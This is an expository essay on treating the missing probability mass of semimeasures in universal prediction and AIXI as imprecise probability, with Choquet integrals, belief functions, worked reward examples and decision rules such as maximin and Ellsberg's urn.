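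The second probability is 1 rather than 0.8 because the missing mass must go to red or blue, even though it belongs to neither in particular. Multiplying each utility by its assigned probability and adding the results would give 5 + 1.2 = 6.2, which is lower than the expected utility in any completion. A completion's expected utility is 10 times the probability of red plus 4 times the probability of blue. This ranges from 7 to 8.2, and the integral equals the minimum, 7.

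The Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value among the completions. A completion gives every event at least the probability that ν gives it, including each event of the form "utility is at least b". A completion's expected value is calculated by the same integral, so it can't be lower than the Choquet integral. The two are equal for the completion that assigns all the missing mass to the worst outcome that mass can go to. In the example, this completion gives the whole 0.2 to blue.

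Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, proved a general version for finitely many outcomes. They showed that for a class of functions to which these semimeasures belong, the Choquet integral is an average of minima. Here, 0.5 of the mass can go only to red, 0.3 can go only to blue, and 0.2 can go to either, so

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × min(10, 4) = 5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 7.

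Infinite sequences need more care, because there are infinitely many outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler extended their representation to infinite spaces in a 1995 paper, *Canonical Representation of Set Functions*. Lemma 12 of Wyeth and Hutter gives the form that semimeasures need:

∮ f dν = ∫ f̲ dP.

The right-hand side is an ordinary expectation over both finite and infinite sequences, under the same measure P that the termination reading uses. The function f̲ agrees with f on infinite sequences, and it assigns each finite sequence x the greatest lower bound of f over the infinite continuations of x. If f is continuous, some continuation attains this bound, so f̲(x) is the value of f at the worst continuation of x.

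We can apply the lemma to their semimeasure that loses half its mass before the first bit and then behaves like fair coin flips. Let f be the value of a bit sequence as a binary fraction, so that all zeros is worth 0 and all ones is worth 1. The half of the mass that P gives to infinite sequences has an average utility of 1/2 and contributes 1/4. The other half sits on the empty sequence, whose worst continuation is all zeros, and contributes nothing, so the lower expectation is 1/4. If the missing half went to all ones instead, we would get the upper expectation, 3/4.

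The Choquet integral is not additive in general. The ticket that pays 10 on red has an integral of 5 and the one that pays 10 on blue has an integral of 3, but the two together have an integral of 10. Each ticket pays when the other doesn't, so the missing mass can't go to the worst outcome for both at once. Schmeidler (1986) showed in *Integral representation without additivity* that additivity can fail only when the two functions rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

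The ignorance reading also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate the semimeasure and a continuous, nonnegative utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet integral from below. This can fail on the termination reading, where an agent can assign any utility to a finite history and so has to estimate the missing probability, which a program can't approximate from below. Ordinary sums of rewards are enough to cause this failure if some rewards are negative. The advantage is modest because the known ways of approximating AIXI only need estimates that eventually converge.

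### Mass on sets of outcomes

In the calculation with minima, the 0.2 behaved like probability attached to the set {red, blue} rather than to either colour. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer built a theory of evidence on this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. In Shafer's version, a mass function m assigns a nonnegative number to every set of outcomes, with zero for the empty set and a total of one. The belief in an event A is the total mass of the sets inside A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. For the light, m(red) = 0.5, m(blue) = 0.3 and m(red or blue) = 0.2, so the belief in red is 0.5 and its plausibility is 0.7.

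In *Choquet Integrals and Belief Functions*, Asano and Kojima (2022) retell Shafer's example of a vase that may be genuine Ming or counterfeit. Someone might put 0.2 on "genuine", 0.2 on "counterfeit" and 0.6 on the set of both, where the 0.6 measures their ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about Chinese porcelain would put the whole mass on the set. An expert who had studied the vase and found the evidence balanced would put 0.5 on each possibility and nothing on the set. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) writes such judgements as triples of probabilities for an assertion, against it, and for "don't know", such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for "the next light is red".

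Dempster's original 1967 construction fits universal prediction even more closely. He started with an ordinary probability distribution over one set of possibilities and a rule that connects each possibility to a set of outcomes rather than a single one. A universal computer that reads random bits provides both. Every input has a definite probability. An input that makes the machine print forever picks out one infinite sequence, while an input that makes it print x and then stop printing picks out the set of all sequences that begin with x. The loss at x is the total probability of the inputs that make the machine stop printing after x, and the belief in an event is the probability that the machine's output guarantees it. The extended semimeasure ν(S) is this probability for the event S, so it is a belief function.

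Many credal sets do not have this structure. Suppose that an agent knows only that none of three possible colours has a probability above 0.5. Any two colours must then have a combined probability of at least 0.5, although any single colour could have a probability of zero. To reproduce these limits, a mass function would have to put 0.5 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. No fixed amount of unallocated belief therefore describes the agent's ignorance. Missing mass is a special case in which the ignorance comes in separate amounts, each confined to a known set of outcomes.

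Belief functions also don't have to represent sets of distributions. Every belief function gives each event its lowest probability across some credal set, but Smets (2000) lists this as only one of several interpretations and blames much of the confusion about Dempster–Shafer theory on people who fail to distinguish them. One can say that the 0.2 supports "red or blue" without assuming there is a correct way to divide it between the two.

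### Why not spread the 0.2 with a prior?

A Bayesian might agree that the agent doesn't know how to divide the 0.2 and propose to treat the division as one more unknown quantity. Let s be the share that goes to red. The agent can put a second-order prior on s, meaning a probability distribution over the possible first-order distributions, and average over it. The probability of red is then

0.5 + 0.2 × E[s],

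where E[s] is the average value of s. If every share is equally likely, this comes to 0.6. It also comes to 0.6 if s is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. In both cases the agent has a single distribution again, one point in the core, and it values waiting at exactly 6. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the general argument, if an agent bases its decisions on such an average, there is no real sense in which its probabilities are imprecise.

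The Bayesian may welcome this, since a single number settles every choice. But the agent needs a prior on s, and by assumption it has no evidence about s. The usual suggestion is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide blue into navy and sky blue and spread the 0.2 evenly over the three colours, red's share is 0.2/3 and its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.567. Waiting is now worth about 5.67 instead of 6, although only the list of colour names has changed. The core gives red a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 with either list.

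Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose we know only that ice takes between 1 and 4 hours to fall a certain distance. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that it takes at most 2 hours is 1/3. If every speed is equally likely, that probability is 2/3. Someone who knows nothing about the duration knows nothing about the speed either, but no single distribution is uniform over both.

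The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, accepts that the results depend on the language we use to describe a problem, but argues that our choice of language already expresses some of our evidence. That is plausible for the light if its designer thought of red and blue as the two basic states. It is harder to accept in universal prediction, where someone can encode the same observations as colours, bits or pairs of bits, and spreading probability evenly can give different results in each encoding.

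A second reply is that a second-order prior does record how much the agent knows, because it determines how quickly new evidence would shift the agent's opinion. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, but one more toss will move the second person's estimate much further. A single distribution over sequences can represent this difference, but the difference has no effect on a choice the agent has to make now, because only the average of s enters the calculation. If an agent should treat the two cases differently before it sees another toss, it needs something other than an average.

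Levi thought that a person who declines to give a precise probability may be perfectly clear about their own opinions and have reached "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, which quotes the remark in its historical appendix, contrasts this with a view often attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, that each of us has precise probabilities but can't see them clearly. An agent built around a universal mixture is closer to Levi's case, because neither its hypotheses nor their weights contain a precise division of the 0.2 for it to discover.

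### What the set represents

The core is a definite mathematical object, but people who use credal sets disagree about what a member of the set is.

Each distribution in the credal set might be a candidate for the true distribution. For example, an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions has a definite chance of producing red, and a credal set can list the chances that are still possible. This reading works for a single defective hypothesis, which we can treat as the partial description "red has a chance of at least 0.5 and blue has a chance of at least 0.3". It does not work for a mixture. Suppose the agent's 0.5 for red comes from a program that always prints red, and its 0.3 for blue comes from one that always prints blue. If either program is right, the true chance of red is 1 or 0, and both lie outside the credal set's range of 0.5 to 0.7.

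The mismatch is complete for the universal mixture, whose core contains no computable measure. A computable measure in the core would give every sequence at least as much probability as the universal mixture does. It would therefore be a computable universal predictor, which Putnam's diagonal argument rules out. So if a computable process produces the observations, as the theory usually assumes, the true distribution is never in the credal set. The set's members are possible opinions for the agent, and each already includes the agent's uncertainty about which program is right.

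The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its name, started from betting. An agent's lower expectation for a ticket is the highest price at which it would buy, and its upper expectation is the lowest price at which it would sell. For the ticket that pays 10 on red, these prices are 5 and 7, so the agent would neither buy nor sell at 6. Miranda (2012) notes that some people would rather give two prices than one precise price that may be wrong.

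Bruno de Finetti, who founded much of the betting approach to probability, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it. If the light must be red or blue, this assumption exposes an agent whose probabilities have a gap to a sure loss. An agent that treats 5 as the fair price for the red ticket and 3 as the fair price for the blue ticket will sell both for 8, then pay out 10 whichever colour appears. To avoid this, it must treat 5 and 3 only as the most it will pay for each ticket. On the termination reading, the light can also go out, in which case neither ticket pays anything, so 8 is a fair price for the pair and the agent can safely buy or sell at these prices.

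Walley, building on earlier work by C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams, replaced de Finetti's assumption with weaker ones. For example, an agent that accepts two bets separately should also accept them together, and should never accept a bet that is certain to lose. The formal appendix of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* states the resulting theorem, that an agent's buying prices meet the conditions exactly when they are the lowest expectations over some set of probability distributions. On this view the set summarizes the prices, and we don't have to regard any member of it as true or even as a possible opinion. The prices also don't fix the set completely. A committee of two members, who give red 0.5 and 0.7, would set the same prices as a committee covering the whole range from 0.5 to 0.7.

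Betting prices are imperfect evidence of ignorance because a person may have other reasons for refusing a bet. Williamson objects that someone could refuse every bet that isn't extremely favourable, which would tell us little about what they believe. The objection matters less for an idealised agent, since we can read the gap directly from its semimeasure. We would then use the gap to explain the prices and would not need the prices to define it.

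### Programs that stop predicting

Wyeth views the members of the core as permissible ways to finish an unfinished prediction. If the universal mixture is only a practical way of combining predictors, a program that outputs nothing after red and blue has simply failed to make a third prediction.

Suppose a weather service combines three forecasters' predictions, weighted by past accuracy, and one forecaster, with a weight of 0.2, doesn't send in a forecast for tomorrow. The service knows the missing forecast's weight and which days it would have covered, but not what it would have predicted. The missing 0.2 is the weight of that unknown forecast, not a 20% chance of no weather tomorrow. Each completion fills in one possible forecast.

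*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules* also states that the core of a mixture of two convex functions is the corresponding mixture of their cores, which supports this picture. The program that always prints red and the one that always prints blue each have a complete distribution, so each core contains only that distribution. The silent program's core contains every distribution over the two colours. Mixing the three cores with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives every distribution in which the probability of red is between 0.5 and 0.7. We get the same set whether we complete the silent program's predictions before mixing or mix first and then allocate the gap.

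This reading also makes better sense of the mass that the universal mixture loses after simple sequences, such as exactly 1,000,000 reds. The agent's models are more likely to break down after these sequences, but this doesn't imply anything about whether the light will break down.

In *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth calls the permanent gap a "Grain of Ignorance". However long the agent thinks, it can't tell whether it has thought for long enough, because a program that is still running might yet print its next symbol. He doubts that any way of rescaling the mixture's probabilities to sum to one is natural or forced, so he treats the set of all possible rescalings as a credal set.

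His point about thinking time suggests another advantage of the ignorance reading. A computer that has run every program for a limited time has only lower bounds on the mixture's probabilities. Some of the gap comes from programs that will never print again and some from programs that are still calculating, and the computer can't distinguish the two. On the ignorance reading it doesn't need to, since neither kind has made a prediction yet. If the computer has established that red has a probability of at least 0.4 and blue at least 0.2, then red lies between 0.4 and 0.8. When the bounds rise to 0.5 and 0.3, the range for red narrows to between 0.5 and 0.7. More computation can remove completions from the set but never add any. An agent that treated the gap as a risk of termination would have put that risk at 0.4 and then lowered it to 0.2, although nothing about the light had changed.

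Wyeth's reading does not show that the agent should treat every completion equally. The weather service might know that the absent forecaster usually agrees with the others, and there might be similar regularities in how the programs in the universal mixture continue. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether someone will find a philosophically justified way to choose one completion.

### Ignorance of what?

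The agent is completely ignorant only about how to divide the missing mass. It is as precise about the other 0.8 as any Bayesian, and that precision needs a justification too. In the universal mixture, the probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer, because that choice determines which programs are short. Another computer might give red at least 0.4 and blue at least 0.45, which leaves a gap of 0.15 and a range for red from 0.4 to 0.55. The core is calculated from the first computer's figures and doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

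Critics of imprecise probability raise a general form of this problem. If it is false precision to say that red has a probability of exactly 0.6, it may also be false precision to say that its probability lies between exactly 0.5 and exactly 0.7. Moving to a set of sets of probabilities would raise the same question again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. That answer is reasonable for a person's opinions, which any model simplifies, but it is less satisfying here because the limits come from a particular programming language, not from a judgement about how much the evidence supports.

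The ignorance also depends on which outcomes are listed as possible. Levi held that every state of belief takes some things for granted, and this agent assumes that the next light will be red or blue. If we add "no more lights" to the list and let the missing mass go there too, the probability of red still ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and that of blue from 0.3 to 0.5, but the probability that the lights stop now ranges from 0 to 0.2. The termination reading is then one of many possible completions, the one that assigns the whole 0.2 to stopping.

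Including stopping on the list of outcomes can greatly change the agent's expectations. If the light is the only warning signal in a mine and its failure is worth −1,000, the upper expectation of waiting is still 7, but the lower expectation falls from 5 to 5 − 200 = −195. The semimeasure is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether stopping belongs on the list before the agent can be ignorant about it, just as someone had to choose the worth of stopping on the termination reading.

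## Where the two readings choose differently

Even with the same probabilities and rewards, an agent may do best to take a risk under one reading of its missing mass and avoid it under the other. Wyeth and Hutter describe a small "perilous" environment in which we can calculate both values by hand.

At each step, the agent takes action 1 or action 2. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by 2⁻ᵗ, starting from t = 1. These weights sum to 1, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of 1.

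### The perilous environment

An agent that always takes action 1 loses no mass, so this policy is worth 1 on both readings.

On the termination reading, an agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks of 1/2 each. The probability of that is 2⁻ᵗ, so the policy is worth

Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ × 2 = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

Action 1 is better. Taking the risk once and then always taking action 1 doesn't help either, since that is worth 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3/4.

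On the ignorance reading, the rewards never stop, and the agent simply doesn't know what they will be once its probabilities run out. Suppose that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The worst completion then gives all the lost mass to histories that pay 1 for ever. The mass that goes missing at step t is 2⁻ᵗ, and the weights from step t onwards sum to 2¹⁻ᵗ, so the lost mass contributes

Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 2¹⁻ᵗ × 1 = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

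The lower expectation of always taking action 2 is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and action 2 is better. The same figure follows from splitting each step's reward into a guaranteed 1 and a possible extra 1. The guaranteed rewards add up to 1 after weighting. The extra at step t has assigned probability 2⁻ᵗ and weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the extras add 1/3.

In the best completion, the lost mass goes to histories that give a reward of 2 forever, and action 2 is worth 2. Its value is therefore between 4/3 and 2, while action 1 is worth exactly 1. Action 2 is better in every completion, so the agent can choose it without a cautious or bold rule. The two readings disagree here only because one assumes there will always be another reward.

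In the worst completion, action 2 yields a reward of 1, even though it yields 2 whenever the environment makes a prediction. The core allows this because it restricts the missing mass only by the history it must continue from. If the agent were certain that action 2 could only yield 2, the missing mass could go only to histories with that reward, and action 2 would be worth exactly 2.

### Adding a reward of zero

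Suppose that 0 is also a possible reward, although the environment still gives it probability zero. Nothing changes on the termination reading. On the ignorance reading, the worst completion now gives reward 0 forever once the agent's probabilities run out. The lost mass therefore contributes nothing, so the lower expectation of action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3.

The upper expectation is still 2, so the agent now needs a decision rule. Under maximin expected utility, it chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, which is action 1, as on the termination reading. This doesn't settle whether an agent should choose by the worst case, but it gives the ignorance reading definite choices to compare.

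An agent that always takes action 2 can expect to collect a third of the total weight of 1 before its probabilities run out, and the other two thirds falls afterwards. If the lowest possible reward is m, the lower expectation is therefore

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × m.

This is 4/3 when m is 1 and 2/3 when m is 0. The two actions have equal value when m is 1/2. The same formula gives the value of action 2 on the termination reading if the agent enters an absorbing state that gives a reward of m at every step. When m is 0, this is the zero-reward state that Martin and colleagues showed to be equivalent to stopping.

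Theorem 11 of Wyeth and Hutter's paper generalises this agreement. If the possible rewards form a finite set that contains 0 and no negative numbers, the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals the standard formula for expected reward, in every environment and for every policy. To see why, take a history that has given some rewards and then stopped. The standard formula counts only those rewards. On the ignorance reading, the history continues, and its worst continuation is a reward of 0 at every later step, because no reward is negative. The total is therefore the same on both readings. Wyeth and Hutter say that the two values match "almost coincidentally".

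The match is with the newer of the two formulas for expected reward, called the recursive value function in the AIXI literature. The older formula counts only histories that reach the final step. In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 reaches step n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the older formula's value for this policy tends to 0 as the final step moves further away. No completion gives the policy a value that low, even if 0 is a possible reward.

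Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a starker case. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues without further rewards. An agent that uses the older formula chooses the tiny reward. Maximin expected utility favours the reward of 1, because the worst that can follow it is a run of zeros. Leike and Hutter recommend the newer formula mainly because it makes a nearly optimal agent easier to approximate, and they take no position on whether environments can really end. Anyone who uses their formula with rewards of 0 or more can also leave that question open.

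AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so we can't tell from its choices which reading is correct. Even the self-preservation that Martin and colleagues proved for such rewards fits both readings, because an agent that expected to keep receiving percepts, but assumed the worst about them, would avoid the same fatal action.

Outside the conditions of the theorem, we can calculate how far apart the two values are. Let u(x) be the utility of stopping after the finite history x, and let u̲(x) be the utility of the worst infinite continuation of x. By the lemma of Wyeth and Hutter that expresses the Choquet integral as an ordinary expectation,

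termination value − lower expectation = Σₓ L(x) × (u(x) − u̲(x)).

The two values are equal whenever stopping is worth the same as the worst continuation at every history where mass goes missing. If stopping is worse than every continuation, the termination value is lower. This happens in the perilous environment when the only rewards are 1 and 2, since any continuation would add to the rewards so far. If some continuation is worse than stopping, the termination value can be higher, as it is when rewards are negative.

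### Subtracting a constant from every reward

If we subtract 2 from every reward in the original example, action 1 gives a reward of −1, action 2 gives a reward of 0, and no other rewards are possible. Action 2's reward is still 1 higher than action 1's at every step, so a designer might expect the agent's choice to stay the same.

On the termination reading, the agent's preference reverses. Action 1 is now worth −1. Action 2 yields 0 until the sequence ends and nothing after that, so it is worth 0, and the agent prefers it. On the ignorance reading, the lost mass goes to histories that yield −1 forever, which gives action 2 a lower expectation of 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−1) = −2/3. This is better than −1, so the agent still chooses action 2.

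The termination values change by different amounts. Action 1 collects the full weight of 1, so subtracting 2 from each reward lowers its value by 2. Action 2 collects only a third of the weight before the sequence ends, so its value falls by only 2/3. If we add any constant c to the original rewards, the two values become 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, which are equal at c = −1/2. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, for example, action 1 is worth 0.4 and action 2 is worth about 0.47, so the agent's choice has reversed even though both rewards are still positive. When an action merely risks ending the sequence, the size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. Martin and colleagues' theorems might suggest that only the sign matters, but they concern actions that are certain to end the sequence.

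The lower expectation of each action falls by exactly 2. Every completion is a full probability distribution, so adding c to the utility of every infinite history adds c to the expected utility in every completion, including the lowest. We can see the same thing in the Choquet integral itself. The formula for nonnegative utilities needs a second term when utilities can be negative:

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db + ∫₋∞^0 [ν(f ≥ b) − 1] db.

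In the coloured-light example, red is worth 10, blue is worth 4, and the lower expectation is 7. If we subtract 10 from each utility, red is worth 0 and blue is worth −6. The first term is then zero. For any b between −6 and 0, only red is worth at least b, so the bracket is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Over a range of length 6, this gives a lower expectation of −3, which is 10 less than before. Simply multiplying each utility by its assigned probability and adding the results would give 6.2 before the subtraction and −1.8 after it. This sum falls by 8 instead of 10 because the assigned probabilities add up to only 0.8.

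If we add a guaranteed payment of 2 to a betting ticket, the most an agent will pay for it should rise by exactly 2. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) compares four standards of consistency for such prices, some much weaker than the usual one, and each of them implies this condition.

An agent on the termination reading doesn't break this rule, because the extra 2 is not certain. The agent receives it in instalments, which stop when the sequence ends. If a designer added 2 to the utility of every history, including finite ones, the agent's ranking of policies would stay the same, as it does for any expected utility. The ranking changes only because the value of stopping stays at zero while the other rewards shift. If the designer adds an explicit absorbing state whose reward starts at 0 and falls by 2 with the others, action 2 is worth 2/3 × (−2)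 = −4/3 after the shift, and the agent still prefers action 1.

Whether a shift should matter depends on whether the sequence can really end. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, includes tasks of both sorts. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends subtracting the average reward from every reward in tasks that never end, which speeds up learning and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It warns against doing this in tasks that finish. In its example, an agent on a grid receives −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Subtracting the average makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good. Adding a positive constant to each reward in such a task rewards the agent for lasting longer, and the agent is right to respond to it.

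On the ignorance reading, the agent is always in a task that never ends, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its choice. We can therefore find the maximin choice in any environment with a finite set of rewards by subtracting the lowest possible reward from all of them and then applying the standard formula. If 1 and 2 are the only rewards in the perilous environment, they become 0 and 1. Action 1 is then worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3, on both readings. Adding 1 back gives the original lower expectations of 1 and 4/3.

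The table below shows the values of the two actions for several sets of possible rewards. In each row, action 2 gives the highest reward and action 1 gives 1 less.

| Possible rewards | Termination: action 1, action 2 | Choice | Lower expectation: action 1, action 2 | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2/3 | 1 | 1, 4/3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2/3 | 1 | 1, 2/3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 | 2 | 0, 1/3 | 2 |
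| −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 2 | −1, −2/3 | 2 |
| −2, −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 2 | −1, −4/3 | 1 |

The last row is the second row with 2 subtracted from every reward. The agent now takes the risk under the termination reading and avoids it under the ignorance reading, the opposite of what it does in the first row. So neither reading is always more cautious.

Under each reading, the agent's choice depends on a detail that a designer could easily overlook. On the termination reading, the detail is where zero lies on the reward scale. On the ignorance reading, it is which rewards the designer lists as possible. Adding a reward that the environment never predicts can reverse the maximin choice, as it does between the first two rows. A designer who has to specify the percepts in advance might include 0 just in case.

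The difference also affects Martin and colleagues' idea of giving a dangerous agent negative rewards so that it will prefer to end its own history. An action that loses all the mass at once has the lowest possible lower expectation, because every later reward could be the worst one. An agent that follows the maximin rule therefore never strictly prefers such an action, whether its rewards are positive or negative. The proposal works only if the agent values stopping in a way that makes it attractive, as the standard formula does.

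### Utilities that no Choquet integral can match

Every agent that follows the maximin rule behaves like some agent on the termination reading. If we set the value of stopping after a history equal to the value of its worst continuation, the two agents rank all policies the same way. The reverse does not hold. Wyeth and Hutter point out that when a designer can assign any continuous utility to finite histories, the resulting expected utilities are not always Choquet integrals.

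The light example shows why. Red is worth 10 and blue is worth 0, and the termination value of waiting is 5 + 0.2d, where d is the value of stopping. This equals the lower expectation of 5 only if d is 0, the value of the worse colour. If d is −1,000, as in the mine, the termination value is far below 5, and no completion gives a value that low. If d is 5, the termination value is 6, which some completion gives, but not the one that is worst for the agent.

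One might hope to reproduce these values with some other non-additive measure on the two colours. A theorem of Schmeidler's rules this out. As *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states it, a rule for valuing functions is a Choquet integral for some such measure exactly when it meets three conditions:

- If one function is at least as high as another for every outcome, the rule gives it at least as high a value.
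- The rule is additive for any two functions that never rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders.
- It gives the constant function 1 a value of 1.

A constant function ranks no outcome above any other, so the second condition always applies to it. The second and third conditions together therefore require that adding 1 to the utility of both colours raise the value of waiting by exactly 1. On the termination reading, with d fixed, the value of waiting rises by only 0.8, so the rule fails the test whatever measure is chosen.

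The termination reading is more flexible, and sometimes a designer needs that. If the light's failure is a real event that could kill people, the designer must be able to assign it a lower utility than either colour. But a separate utility for stopping describes nothing if the missing mass only reflects programs that have stopped making predictions, and the extra freedom then gives the designer another way to make mistakes.

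### Approximating the two values

A program can approximate the Choquet integral from below, but not always a termination value. We can see where this difference comes from by rewriting the lower expectation as a sum over finite histories. Let x′ be the history x without its last step. Then, for a continuous utility function,

∮ u dν = u̲(ε) + Σₓ ν(x) × (u̲(x) − u̲(x′)),

where the sum runs over all histories of at least one step. The agent starts with the worst outcome possible, and each new step can only raise the worst case, because it rules out some continuations and adds none. Every difference in the sum is therefore zero or positive. When a program finds a higher lower bound for some ν(x), its estimate of the whole sum rises or stays the same.

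If the only rewards are 1 and 2, the sum for the agent that always takes action 2 starts at 1. Each reward of 2 raises the worst case by 2⁻ᵗ and has probability 2⁻ᵗ, so together these rewards add 1/3, for a total of 4/3. If the rewards are −1 and 0 instead, the sum starts at −1 and ends at −2/3.

The standard termination value is a sum in which each history's probability ν(x) is multiplied by a discounted reward. If the reward is −1, a program's estimate of the value falls whenever the program raises its lower bound on that history's probability. When all the rewards are zero or negative, a program can approximate the value from above, but typically not from below. When the rewards have mixed signs, successive estimates may go up and down.

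Theorem 16 of Wyeth and Hutter's paper states the result for continuous, nonnegative utilities that a program can approximate from below. It also covers the value of the best policy, since a program can work on many policies in parallel and record the highest lower bound it has found. A designer who knows how low the utility can go can get around the restriction to nonnegative utilities by shifting the utility up to zero, approximating the integral, and shifting the result back. The restriction matters more on the termination reading, where shifting the rewards can change which policy is best.

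Lower bounds alone don't tell an agent which policy to choose. If a program has established that one policy is worth at least 0.5 and another at least 0.4, the second may still be better. Leike and Hutter require only that estimates converge, which is a weaker condition, and they prove that, for nonnegative rewards and the newer formula, such estimates are enough to find a policy as close to the best as we like. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that approximation from below does not directly improve this result. With a discount such as 2⁻ᵗ, a program can also produce convergent estimates for negative rewards, since it can ignore rewards too distant to make much difference and its estimates for the rest still converge.

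Wyeth and Hutter do mention one use for the stronger property. It can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, approaches the ideal agent as those limits grow. How close it gets depends on the strength of the proof system AIXItl uses to show that its estimates are sound.

Observing a history h creates another complication, because a program can't in general approximate conditional probabilities from below. Wyeth and Hutter answer that the agent can leave out the division by ν(h). It can fix its own past actions and compare policies by their undivided values on the histories that begin with h. Dividing all these values by the same number would not change their order, so the agent makes the same choice without dividing.

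## Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

In the perilous environment with possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, always taking action 2 has an expected value between 2/3 and 2, while always taking action 1 has an expected value of exactly 1. An agent that follows maximin expected utility takes action 1 because it compares the lowest expected value of each option. Its credal set does not require this choice, since the set describes what the agent believes and the agent needs a separate rule for acting on those beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter use the worst case in their calculations, but they concede that treating semimeasures as imprecise probabilities does not in itself justify pessimism.

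### Rules for choosing with a credal set

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a more flexible rule than maximin in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, he was interested in situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, and he scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst possible utilities. With a credal set, we can average the upper and lower expectations instead:

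score = α × upper expectation + (1 − α) × lower expectation.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives maximin. Action 2 scores 2/3 + (4/3)α, so the agent takes the risk if α is above 1/4.

In the coloured-light example, this amounts to giving a share α of the missing 0.2 to the colour with the best payoff and the rest to the colour with the worst, so the completion changes with the bet. If α is 0.3, a ticket that pays 10 on red is worth 5.6 and a ticket that pays 10 on blue is worth 3.6. These values add up to 9.2, although the two tickets together always pay 10.

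Maximality ranks option A above option B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. It permits any option that isn't ranked below another. Since action 2 is better than action 1 in some completions and worse in others, maximality permits both and doesn't help the agent decide between them.

Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits an option only if it is the best available option under at least one distribution. It also permits both actions here, but it can be stricter than maximality when there are three or more options. Suppose the agent can choose a ticket that pays 10 on red, a ticket that pays 15 on blue, or a sure 5.5. If red's probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, the red ticket is worth between 5 and 7 and the blue ticket between 4.5 and 7.5. Neither ticket is worth more than 5.5 under every distribution, so maximality permits the sure payment.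 But the red ticket is worth at least 6 if red's probability is 0.6 or more, and the blue ticket is worth more than 6 otherwise. The sure payment is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility forbids it.

Maximin chooses this option because its lower expectation, 5.5, is the highest of the three. Levi thought an agent should use caution only to choose among the options that E-admissibility permits. Such an agent would take the red ticket, whose lower expectation is 5, over the remaining option, whose lower expectation is 4.5.

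Randomising changes the picture. If the agent takes the red ticket with probability 0.6 and the blue ticket with probability 0.4, its expected payment is

0.6 × 10p + 0.4 × 15(1 − p) = 6

whatever the probability p of red. Maximin now prefers this lottery to 5.5, and maximality no longer permits the sure payment.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people are cautious about unknown probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays a fixed prize.

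| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. No single distribution fits both choices. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black. Yellow wins in both III and IV, so the second choice requires black to be more probable than red.

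Maximin fits both, since it compares worst-case chances of winning, and 1/3 is above 0 and 2/3 is above 1/3. The urn also has the structure of a semimeasure. If we first record whether the ball is red, and then which other colour it is if not, "not red" has probability 2/3, but none of that 2/3 is assigned to a specific colour.

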